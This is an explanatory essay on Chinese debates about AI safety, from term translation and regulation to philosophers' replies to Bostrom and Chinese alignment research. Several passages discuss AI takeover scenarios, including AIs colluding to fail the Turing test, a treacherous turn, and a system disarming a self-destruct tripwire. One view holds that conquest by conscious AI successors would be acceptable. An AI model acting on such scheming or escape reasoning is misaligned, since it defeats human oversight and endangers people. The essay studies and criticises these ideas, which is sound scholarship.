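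Jeffrey Ding almost always translates 安全 as "safety/security", with the slash. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists five categories of test from the industry ministry's think tank, all with "safety/security" in their names. The tests cover AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of the platforms companies use to develop models, and the use of AI agents to automate 安全 work, where AI does the protecting.

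The results are just as mixed. In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which included tests of their coding. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", which here is a grade of risk. CAICT and Ant Group also found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of content risk. According to the same report, researchers at Peking University discovered that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly. This fault has nothing to do with a model resisting being stopped.

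"Safety/security" is ugly and tiring to read repeatedly. But always using "safety" would make CAICT look like a Western alignment laboratory, and always using "security" would make it look like a cybersecurity company.

#### Does official AI safety mean censorship?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in July 2025 that Western researchers had been too quick to assume that China meant the same thing by the term as they did. He was responding to several people, including Sheehan, who had argued that official uses of the term were beginning to include international concerns, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who had written that China cares about the same safety risks.

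Colville's main evidence is a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. They require developers to test a model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to update the bank at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 "main safety and security risks", starting with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. A company must register a model with the regulator and meet its standards before launching the model in China. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December pledge had contributed to the standards, so Colville thinks the standards indicate what the signatories understood by 安全.

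Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's named some programmes but added similar praise. He points out that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion, so what China calls a safety measure may count as a danger on those lists.

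This evidence shows that the official meaning of AI safety includes political control of content, though the term may also cover other things. A few questions about Uyghurs and Taiwan reveal that finished products are censored, but not whether the same companies also test for deception or self-replication.

A 2024 document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, contains both meanings. Wasil and Durgin quote its list of forbidden content, which begins with violations of core socialist values. They also quote a passage in which the committee tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. This passage plainly refers to technical danger, since self-replication is not a censorship problem. Sheehan cites a 2024 *People's Daily* article that calls for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models, which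 is also hard to read as a demand for censorship.

The rules on content are stricter, however. The TC260 document instructs companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day, but only asks them to "pay close attention" to self-replication. An interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, which ChinAI recommends, describes a similar gap in the regulation of the most advanced AI, which does not require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government. Colville is right about what regulators check most thoroughly, but the word has also acquired a second use, as Sheehan says.

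### AGI and the intelligence explosion

通用 means "for general use" and is the opposite of 专用 (zhuānyòng), "for a special purpose". 通用人工智能 can therefore mean either AGI or AI that can do more than one job. Chinese translators often use the same term for "general-purpose AI" in the European Union's AI Act, a category that covers models already on sale.

Whether a government plan uses 通用人工智能 to mean "general-purpose AI" or "AGI" matters a great deal, because analysts abroad look to these plans for signs that China has joined a race to AGI. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading of Beijing's use of the term in 2017. That reading was less safe by April 2023, when a Politburo statement called for attention to 通用人工智能 and to the prevention of risks. The statement came five months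 after the release of ChatGPT, and its wording allows either translation.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, is clearer. It calls for exploring paths towards 通用人工智能, and separately for developing 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", alongside models for particular industries. Qian reads this as an explicit distinction between AGI and general-purpose models, and the grammar supports that reading. Companies already sell general-purpose models, so there would be little point in exploring paths towards them.

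Even so, the plan does not adopt the Silicon Valley idea of AGI. The sentence about AGI also mentions robots and swarms of agents, and the term does not appear in the executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, which is a different goal from software that rewrites itself.

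"Intelligence explosion" has a literal Chinese translation, 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. The alternative, 智能爆发, uses a word for volcanic eruptions, epidemics and sudden market growth. Some readers take it as a looser "burst" and miss the feedback loop that made the original idea frightening. A headline about an AI 爆发 is more likely to be about sales. The choice of word matters less when an author explains the mechanism, as Huang, Gao and colleagues did in 2021. They described a system that repeatedly improves itself, and warned that after an intelligence explosion the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

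The Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, 递归自我改进, is exact but uncommon. Qian gives two examples of Chinese organisations doing something close to it without using the name. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a "self-evolving closed loop" that fed a system's experience with tools back into its training, and reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think the two organisations are hiding their ambitions. A laboratory can automate its own research without citing any theory of self-improvement, and Chinese researchers have no incentive to use the term. But an analyst who searched only for 递归自我改进 would miss both examples.

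### Superintelligence, and Washington's new name for AI

Until September 2026, superintelligence was one of the easier terms to translate. 超级智能 had been the title of Bostrom's book in Chinese since 2015. The translator of Urban's essay preferred 超人工智能, "super artificial intelligence", which made it the highest of three levels, above weak and strong AI. The 智慧 in the traditional-character title, 《超智慧》, can also mean "wisdom", which suits Bostrom's definition because it includes general wisdom. In Taiwan, though, 智慧 is the normal word for the "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence".

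On 22 September Donald Trump told the United Nations that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and invited the rest of the world to do the same. According to Guancha, he said in the same speech that the people who once predicted death from global warming were now predicting it from AI. An executive order followed a week later. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to federal correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws, and for now keeps the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films.

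American usage has not settled. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department web page that introduces a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Giella also notes that the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalized words.

Trump's new name for AI and the older term "superintelligence" are both written 超级智能 in Chinese, which has no capital letters and puts no spaces between words. A Chinese reader has to work out from the context whether an American is talking about a machine that could outthink humanity or about any AI, including a spam filter. 南风窗 uses the term both ways in one article. It reports Trump's new name and objects that 超级智能 already has a fixed meaning, which it traces to Bostrom in 2014, though he had defined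 the English term by 2003. Later it uses 超级智能 in the older sense, for what a former Anthropic researcher accused the leading laboratories of racing to build.

Beijing had to respond almost immediately, because Trump and Xi met that week and American officials used the new term to present the results. On 26 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry about it. The ministry replied that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American 提法 (tífǎ, "formulation"). It added that the technology is still developing and that all sides can discuss the matter and look for consensus. Xinhua carried the reply in full.

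CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) highlights the friendliest word in the ministry's reply, but the ministry did not use Trump's term. Its reply uses 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) three times and never mentions 超级智能 (superintelligence). The list of summit results that the Hong Kong China News Agency published the same day also still refers to a Chinese–American dialogue on 人工智能. The most likely explanation is that, right after a summit, the ministry did not want to argue about a word or give up its own term.

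Commentators were freer to object. In the *China Youth Daily* article *观察｜从特朗普给AI改名说起* (roughly "Trump's renaming of AI"), Guan Jianbin (关健斌, 2026) called the change a bid for the power to define the technology. Guan, who heads an institute at the State Council's Development Research Center, a government think tank, suspected that it was also meant to play down talk of AI risk and help Silicon Valley raise money. He objected that scholars reserve 超级智能 for a hypothetical intelligence far beyond the human level, which is essentially Bostrom's definition, and that applying the term to present-day products inflates expectations.

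Jiang Yuhao argued in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that a new name would do nothing about AI's weak effect on productivity outside the information technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

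## How did Chinese philosophers answer the arguments?

Chinese scholars in the humanities began answering these arguments within months of the Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*. Some wanted to stop the technology. Others thought machines would never become clever enough to be dangerous, and a few thought it would be no disaster if machines replaced us. Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious, but many of the Chinese replies do.

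### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, accepts the label of technological pessimist. In April 2015 he told the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things humans were doing. In the article, Liu Liyuan's *人工智能是人类的“终结者”吗？* (roughly "Is AI humanity's Terminator?", 2015), he also rejects the argument that a made thing can never surpass its maker, saying that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents. In 2019 Jack Ma was still relying on the argument Jiang had rejected.

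Jiang cited forecasts that AI might need decades to reach human level, and then two to thirty years more to reach superintelligence. He expected people to start losing control at the human-level stage. To show what to watch for, he described a board-game program on his own computer that studied strong players' games online and came to beat him more than 80% of the time. Then he found an old Ming dynasty opening that was missing from the online databases, and his winning rate rose to 70%. A programmer could fix this by adding a rule to learn from any opponent who keeps winning. Jiang would be frightened if a program wrote such a rule for itself, though he admitted that there was hardly any evidence of this happening.

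He also thought people might not notice in time, because any AI systems that planned a revolt would agree among themselves to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Bostrom's book has a similar idea, the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is too strong to stop.

Two other experts in the article disagreed with Jiang. Li Jie (李杰) of the University of Cincinnati said software cannot think for itself and learns only within the field its programmers chose. Chen Zifu (陈自富), a doctoral student in the history of science, thought scientists were very far from simulating a brain. Chen's point is a good objection to a plan to copy the brain, though AlphaGo won without copying one.

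Jiang's fullest exchange with scientists took place on 8 July 2017, in front of more than 300 people in Shanghai. According to Wenhui Bao's transcript, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* (roughly "AI: sprinting for originality while braking for ethics", 2017), he began by saying that AI experts promise new jobs will replace the old ones, but also predict that machines will be able to do more than 90% of all jobs, presumably including the new ones. Jiang concluded that mass unemployment would make society irreversibly unstable and that AI might eventually destroy humanity. He did not explain how the instability would lead to humanity's destruction, which is the weakest part of his case.

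His better argument was about timing. He compared developing AI to raising a tiger while telling yourself that it is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He argued that it makes more sense to think about the danger before deciding whether to keep a tiger at all. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, replied that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about whether the thing can be done.

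The neuroscientist Lin Longnian saw a 50% chance that humans would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out humans. Jiang asked why anyone would build them, then. Lin answered that American and British scientists would carry on, and that a country that stopped would end up like China a century ago, too backward to defend itself.

Jiang granted the point. He sorts technologies into four types and puts AI in the type that is controversial but that a country now has to develop. He said China should approach military AI in the same spirit as its early nuclear and satellite programmes. He added that Einstein had urged the United States to build the atomic bomb and later signed a manifesto calling for a ban on using it. Although Jiang wanted to stop some technologies at the source, he did not think China could stop AI alone. An agreement between countries would fit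 his premises, but he did not propose one in the debate.

### Zhao Tingyang's conditions

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a political solution. His 2018 essay divides the dangers of AI into "near worries" and "distant worries" (近忧, 远虑), echoing Confucius's saying that people who give no thought to the distant future will soon have worries close at hand. Ding summarizes the near worries as a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. The distant worry is superintelligence. Zhao accepts Bostrom's view that it is an existential risk, but he treats its arrival as a change in the order of being, not only as the invention of a dangerous tool. He sets three conditions for safety.

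People would need practically boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that they and the machine had no reason to compete for resources. This only partly answers the argument from instrumental convergence, because plentiful energy would be enough for a machine with modest goals but not for the paperclip maker, which would also need unlimited matter.

To block recursive self-improvement, designers would also have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. Bostrom's book discusses similar devices, which he calls tripwires. But a system intelligent enough to try to rewrite itself would also have a reason to disarm the bomb first. It could also leave its own code alone and build a second machine without a bomb.

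The last condition is a new kind of politics that Zhao calls Tianxia, "all under heaven", a world order that would include every country. It is the most original of the three conditions, and it addresses the problem Jiang could not solve, because countries that belong to one political order have less reason to race each other. But world politics would have to be transformed before the technology arrives.

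Qin Zizhong (秦子忠) objects to an earlier step. In *人工智能的心智及其限度* (roughly "The mind of AI and its limits"), he points out that Zhao defines human self-consciousness without showing how a machine would acquire it or how anyone could test for it. Qin proposes a test. He thinks mental activity follows a ranking of values that is connected and transitive, meaning that a mind can compare any two things it values, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C. The ranking covers what the mind values in itself, what it values in its goals, and how the two relate.

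The proposal is clearer than most writing on machine consciousness, but its test would be easy to pass. A chess program already ranks positions consistently, and nobody thinks it is self-aware. The requirement to value oneself is harder to meet, but instrumental convergence could produce behaviour that looks very much like self-regard.

Zhao later published a short book about AI in 2022. Zhou begins a review of it, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, by mentioning a vague feeling that Chinese philosophy might struggle with the questions AI poses.

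Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) of Fudan University also writes about an "upgrade of existence". In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly "Rethinking the continuity theory of AI", 2025), published in the leading journal *Social Sciences in China*, he criticises the view that AI develops continuously from programmable computers through machine learning to today's chatbots, and eventually to superintelligence. He compares its real development to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One crack is technical and appears when a tool becomes an agent. Another appears when a machine becomes a knower in its own right, and a third concerns existence itself. If Yang is right, methods that control today's models may fail with later ones. But he mostly describes changes in how we should classify machines, and ordinary engineering improvements may be enough to bring those changes about.

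### He Huaihong on human limits

He Huaihong (何怀宏) of Peking University thinks the main danger may come from people. In *Within the Limits of Human Nature* (2021), he starts from the claim that people have become much better at controlling things than at controlling themselves. He thinks human nature can improve, but doubts that everyone can improve or that anyone can do so without limit. In his view, a modern myth of endless progress in one direction pushes technology beyond what people can control and moral demands beyond what they can bear. He would consider constant rebalancing instead, with a basic morality binding on everyone and less pursuit of material wants.

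This argument has no premise about what machines would do, so it can hold even if instrumental convergence is false. It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's early advice to hurry but be careful, since He Huaihong thinks people are not careful enough. But Lin's answer to Jiang also counts against He Huaihong, because people who learn restraint will still share the planet with people who haven't.

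### Xu Yingjin against the films

Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾), a philosopher at Fudan, blames films for much of the fear of AI. In *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (2022), he argues that a film needs characters an audience can care about, while real AI is too mathematical to put on screen. No audience, he says, would sit through a character explaining convolutional neural networks for five minutes. So screenwriters turn the AI into a person with a temperament and values, and that picture influences viewers' opinions on policy.

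In the philosophical core of the article, Xu attacks the idea of an all-seeing machine. His main example is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which calculates that it must kill some people to save the rest.

1. Computing power is not knowledge. Nobody can calculate a missile's path without a theory of aerodynamics, which researchers took a long time to develop.
2. On open questions, people have no agreed theory to supply. Any answer to the trolley problem, about whether to kill one person to save several, presupposes a theory of ethics, and people disagree about which one is right.
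3. Because AI gets its wisdom from people, it cannot rise above the present ceiling of human wisdom.

Xu then shows that VIKI reasons badly. VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people and concludes that there isn't enough to go round, ignoring that people produce as well as consume, that ageing populations shrink, and that people belong to families and nations with claims of their own.

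The third step is doubtful. AlphaGo, which learned partly by playing against itself, is an obvious counterexample. Xu replies that its methods would not easily carry over to activities without clear rules. He wrote this in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and his technical claims now look weaker. For instance, he thought existing techniques could hardly produce a program that talks as freely as the one in the film *Her*, but companies now sell programs like that to the public.

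Xu's argument would fail even with a newer example, because it shows only that VIKI would be mistaken, and a mistaken machine can still be dangerous, as the paperclip maker is. Xu also remarks that he cannot imagine any organisation wanting to build an automatic firing system entirely outside human control, but nobody in Bostrom's story wants a machine outside human control either.

### Would it matter if the machines were conscious?

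In *How Will "Strong Artificial Intelligence" Change the World?* (2016), Zhai Zhenming (翟振明) and Peng Xiaoyun (彭晓芸) of Sun Yat-sen University refer to the Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in six of their 23 notes. But they reach almost the opposite conclusion from Bostrom, because they divide AI by consciousness rather than ability.

They count AlphaGo, and every other machine built without quantum mechanics, as a tool that has no experiences, even if it "learns" metaphorically or passes the Turing test. If such a machine gets out of control, it does so the way an aircraft or a dam does. Strong AI, in their sense, would have a mind of its own. They suspect that building it would require quantum physics, a view that relies on a speculative theory of consciousness.

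Zhai and Peng say that if anyone built such a being, we would owe it the same rights and dignity as a human. We would have created a new subject without designing its individual character, much as parents do, so we should think of it as our descendant. Descendants normally outlive their ancestors and take over from them, and nobody calls that the end of the world. Even if the newcomers rose up and conquered us, they argue, it would only be one more of history's many conquests. They think people who fear extinction have mistaken a personal attachment for a value judgement.

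Zhai and Peng's argument is reassuring only if our successors have lives worth caring about. The paperclip machine need not be a successor of that kind. It could be skilled enough to remove us without being conscious, and then nobody would be left to inherit anything.

Yu Hai (于海), a Fudan sociologist, also drew on consciousness in his reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told a Beijing audience in July 2017 that inorganic beings would gradually bring the organic human species to an end. Writing in Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu said Harari had contradicted himself by admitting that machines so far have intelligence without consciousness. In Yu's view, an unconscious machine could not put an end to us. He argued that it might predict what most people like, but would never understand why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*. That may well be true, but a machine could control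 a power grid without understanding either work.

At the Shanghai debate, Wei Hui had suggested a law, modelled on the rules for cloning, that would require researchers to stop before simulating human consciousness. Lin instead expected governments to invest heavily in conscious robots. Wei's law would be enough if only a conscious machine could threaten us, but if Bostrom is right that an unconscious one could too, engineers could obey the law and still lose control.

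Han Shuifa (韩水法) of Peking University also looks for an optimistic answer, but he bases it on changes in people. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (roughly "Humanism in the age of AI", 2019), he accepts that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even exterminate humans. But he argues that people sharpen their own minds by inventing and improving AI, and that from now on they will consciously promote their own evolution. He complains that people commonly deny that humans must change, then despair because machines are overtaking them. His optimism requires people to improve about as fast as the machines, and an intelligence explosion would leave them no time to do so.

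### Does harmony make Chinese thinkers less afraid?

Western readers have often learned about Chinese philosophy of AI through a cultural explanation by Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute's China Center. The institute began bringing Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together in late 2017. CITIC Press, which had also published Bostrom, released the resulting volume in March 2020. It has 17 contributors and more than 300 pages, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*. Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* lists the later English edition as free to download.

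In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song gives three reasons why there has been much less panic about existential risk in China than in the West. First, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humans above the rest of nature, and Daoism already includes many immortals, so an AI could be just another kind of super-being. Second, the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, teaches that constant change is normal. Third, all three traditions teach people to examine and improve themselves, which shifts attention from AI to the people who make it.

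The essay contains evidence against this. Song reports that Confucian scholars seem to be the most alarmed, because care robots threaten the family ties on which their ethics rests. She says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so the old belief cannot easily explain what most Chinese people feel today. She also notes that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will become more intelligent than humans, which is reason enough not to panic, whether or not Daoism influences them.

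Disbelief also seems to have lasted. In *ASI: Minority Report* (Yang, 2025), published in April 2025, scholars from several Chinese universities called for treating superintelligence as a real and approaching problem. They accepted that theirs was still a minority view.

If Song were right, writers who draw on the old traditions would be calmer than those who don't, but that pattern is hard to find. Zhao, who named his world order after a classical idea, called superintelligence an existential risk. His chapter in Song's collection is titled "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble". In the Shanghai debate, Yu Hai objected to human extinction by quoting the line that the great virtue of heaven and earth is to give life. The line comes from a commentary in the *Book of Changes*, which Song treats as a source of calm.

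In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei draw on the old principle that the Way should govern technique (以道驭术) to argue that people should not build everything they can build. They want assessments before decisions, and pauses during development for reflection and adjustment.

The AI scientist Zeng Yi is probably the clearest case. He wrote the collection's chapter on building a "harmonious society" of humans and AI, but he sees harmony as something people have to work for and could fail to achieve. Three years later he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Shen (2023) that six months was too short to prepare for the risks, and that AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026),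 he still argued that safety should come first.

The calmer authors mostly argue from other sources. Xu relies on the limits of software, and Zhai and Peng on universal reason and quantum physics. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan Wei gives the Marxist answer that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, which depends on the mode of production. This has the same weakness as the "double-edged sword", since a socialist laboratory could also give its machine the wrong goal.

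Some of the most alarmed writers make no use of the traditions either. Jiang drew on jobs, films and the history of the nuclear bomb. Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned in *人工智能风险研究* (roughly "Research on AI risk", 2020) that current governance would struggle to contain strong AI, because ethical rules lose their force, companies fail to police themselves and innovators treat nothing as off limits. He wanted a new field of study, including a "science of machine risk". The philosopher Wang Xingfu stated the human-centred worry plainly in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (roughly "Posthuman civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question", 2023), asking whether a conscious AI would push humans off their "throne" and take it.

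These couple of dozen writers weren't chosen at random, so they can't show whether Chinese philosophers are on average calmer about AI than Western ones, but they do show that a philosopher's tradition doesn't determine how calm they are. Big Think makes a similar criticism of Song, pointing out that early practitioners of the schools she cites often rebuked machines. In a famous story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, a gardener carries water to his vegetables in a jar. He refuses to use a labour-saving device to draw the water because he believes that people who have machines end up with machine-like hearts.

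### Whose values?

Before "value alignment" (价值对齐) became a common term in China, several of these writers had already raised its main difficulties. In Liu's 2015 article, Chen Zifu in effect doubted that alignment could work at all, saying that human knowledge is a jumble and human values are plural, so nobody could control what values an AI would form from them.

Xu adds a political difficulty. He argues that because human interests conflict, anyone trying to build them all into one system would have to choose a standpoint, such as that of one nation. The system would then make that group's bias permanent and sharpen its quarrels with other groups. Xu thinks a fight between people, some of them using the system, is likelier than the war between machines and humanity shown in films. This is the strongest part of his article, and it doesn't depend on any claim about what software can do.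 It also makes Bostrom's problem harder, since a team that cannot agree on the right goal is unlikely to specify it correctly.

Zhai and Peng had a similar worry about Stuart Russell's suggestion that programmers turn human values into code. They feared that a few people would control the technology and use it to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity in ways that are convenient and hard to see. They wanted development to be open, so that no small group with power or capital could monopolise it, and they wanted philosophers, artists and social scientists to look for the moral choices hidden in the engineering. This is a pointed request in China, although they did not mention the government.

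Since ChatGPT's release, philosophers have discussed alignment as a school of thought as well as an engineering problem. In *AI 时代的数智治理* (roughly "Governance in the age of AI", 2025), Chen Yun contrasts "superalignment", the project of aligning systems more capable than people, with effective accelerationism, the movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Chen starts from the German sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, the skill of finding efficient means, and value rationality, which concerns what is worth doing for its own sake. In Weber's terms, the orthogonality thesis holds that a machine could have any amount of instrumental rationality without value rationality.

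Chen's remedies, however, are mostly for people. They include defending the human being as a subject, reforming education, and using "Eastern wisdom" to balance the anxieties of modern life. Chen ends with a humanist declaration calling for a new Renaissance, beyond both technological utopia and doom. None of this includes a method an engineer could use to give a machine value rationality. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues also join the two levels in *放心与放大* (roughly "Reassuring people and enlarging them"). They discuss value alignment alongside human-machine alliances and the risk of a "megamachine", a term that usually means a whole society organised like a machine.

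Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University look for a way for humans and AIs to live in peace that doesn't require humans to give AIs their values. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, they reject the idea that systems like ChatGPT could amount to general intelligence, but they think an AI could in principle be conscious. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what its states do, whatever it is made of. A future society might therefore include several kinds of intelligent beings, and Wang and Ma use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that these beings could live in harmony.

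This version of harmony draws on game theory rather than Confucius, and it can be checked. Selfish players can cooperate when they expect to meet again and each has something the other needs. People could offer a moderately capable AI electricity, repairs and legal protection. A superintelligence that could provide all of these for itself would have much less reason to cooperate.

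## What do Chinese AI scientists believe, and what safety research do they do?

Huang Tiejun, who later endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's book about controlling AI, first wrote about superhuman machines as something to look forward to. In a 2015 essay, he found no fundamental obstacle to building a "superbrain", a machine equal or superior to the human brain. He argued that engineers could copy the brain in hardware or in simulation, that electronic parts can outperform living cells, and that machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves repeatedly. He expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

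According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang hoped the superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity and that people could merge into its evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic and that the machines could be angels or devils. So he accepted the first step of Bostrom's argument but leaned against the second, because he hoped a more intelligent machine would also be more generous. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that.

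### From the superbrain to the 45-degree law

Zhou Zhihua (周志华) of Nanjing University, who wrote one of China's standard machine learning textbooks, came to the opposite conclusion in 2018. In an article for the China Computer Federation's magazine, he argued that mainstream AI research had never aimed at strong AI, meaning a machine with a mind of its own, and that existing methods alone would not produce it. He thought researchers should not try to build strong AI even if it were possible. This goes further than Russell, who wants to design such machines differently. But most researchers would give up nothing by accepting Zhou's position, since by his account they weren't trying to build strong AI anyway.

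By 2021 Huang was writing about devils as well as angels. The paper on AGI risk that he published that year with Gao Wen and five other researchers, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, was one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. Besides the account of an intelligence explosion, it traces the danger to three sources:

1. Nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does.
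2. Algorithms and hardware are unreliable.
3. The machine's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable.

The countermeasures are to understand AI systems better, to align and control them, and to standardise their architecture, training, data and security. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares the three sources to an older Western list of problems: assurance (being able to inspect and correct a system), robustness (behaving safely in unexpected conditions) and specification (giving the system the right goal). The first two match well, but the third doesn't, because a machine can have the wrong goal without being conscious.

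The same essay calls the paper meandering and perhaps confused, and gives good examples. The paper proposes basing AGI on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, partly because this would help the system develop a consciousness like ours, but elsewhere it says consciousness is what makes a machine evade human control. It also says meta-learning should make models easier to interpret, but a mechanism general enough to learn everything could well be harder to understand than several simple ones. Later it recommends evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions over many generations, as a feasible way to give AGI human values. The next paragraph says that giving AGI human values would be extremely difficult and that the only way is to emulate a whole human brain.

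An engineer could not build anything from these instructions, so the paper is better evidence of what its authors worried about than of any ability to prevent it.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua thinks people have already lost control of AI, in the sense that neural networks behave unpredictably. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only when machines came close to human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. This unpredictability is a problem of robustness. A program that misreads a road sign is out of control in this sense, but people can still switch it off.

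Zhang divides the history of AI into three generations. The first relied on rules written by experts and was rigid. The second learns from data and is hard to control or explain. He hopes the third will combine the strengths of both, but he doubts that any generation can be both intelligent and obedient. If people want intelligent machines, he says, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and must allow them some freedom and initiative. This is hard to reconcile with the official demand for controllable AI. Russell would answer that a machine can show initiative in finding out what people want and still let them stop it.

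On the more distant danger, Zhang has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that by this he means a combination of long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. If so, his view is much closer to Bostrom's than his wording implies, and the same may be true of Huang and Gao. But a regulator who took the word "consciousness" literally would face the same problem as Wei Hui's proposed law against simulating consciousness.

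Andrew Yao (姚期智) has given the bluntest warning of any leading Chinese scientist. Yao, also at Tsinghua, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He took up the subject publicly in 2023, when he joined Western scientists in calling for global action on AI safety. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech, in which Yao blamed the danger on both the nature of computers and malicious people. The audience included foreign guests, so he may have been speaking partly to them. But Xi Jinping had sent him a public letter of praise the month before, so he had little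 need to impress anyone by predicting extinction.

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, took up AI safety later than Huang or Zhang. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, but his public statements on safety are more recent. His main idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. On a graph of one against the other, progress would follow a 45-degree line. He introduced it shortly after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures.

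The slogan is hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit, and rescaling either axis changes the angle. Equal progress also preserves any initial gap. If capability starts at 10 and safety at 2, and each rises by 5, capability is still ahead by 8. Zhou complains that safety is far behind, so by his own account it needs to improve faster than capability for a while.

The paper that sets out the law also contains a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal reasoning. The lowest rung holds techniques that make a system approximately aligned, such as training it on examples of good answers. The middle rung holds techniques for intervening in a system. Techniques on the highest rung would let the system reflect on its actions and on what people value, which resembles Russell's machine that keeps revising its idea of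 human preferences.

Some of the sorting looks arbitrary. The ladder puts machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, on the lowest rung and training from human feedback on the middle one, though both can work by adjusting a model to stop unwanted behaviour. It also lists "scalable oversight", or supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, as an available method, though at present it is still a goal.

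In a 2025 paper on "superalignment", Zeng Yi and his colleagues propose "co-alignment", in which humans and AI would adjust their values to each other over time and live together in a sustainable society. People would keep the final decision and use automated tools to help check what a system does. The system would have a model of itself, empathy and the ability to reflect, so that it could work out for itself what is good for others.

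Co-alignment allows for the possibility that a superintelligence could outgrow any rule imposed on it. But if human values may change too, a persuasive machine could reach agreement by changing what people want. The proposal needs a way to tell whether people have learned something or merely given in.

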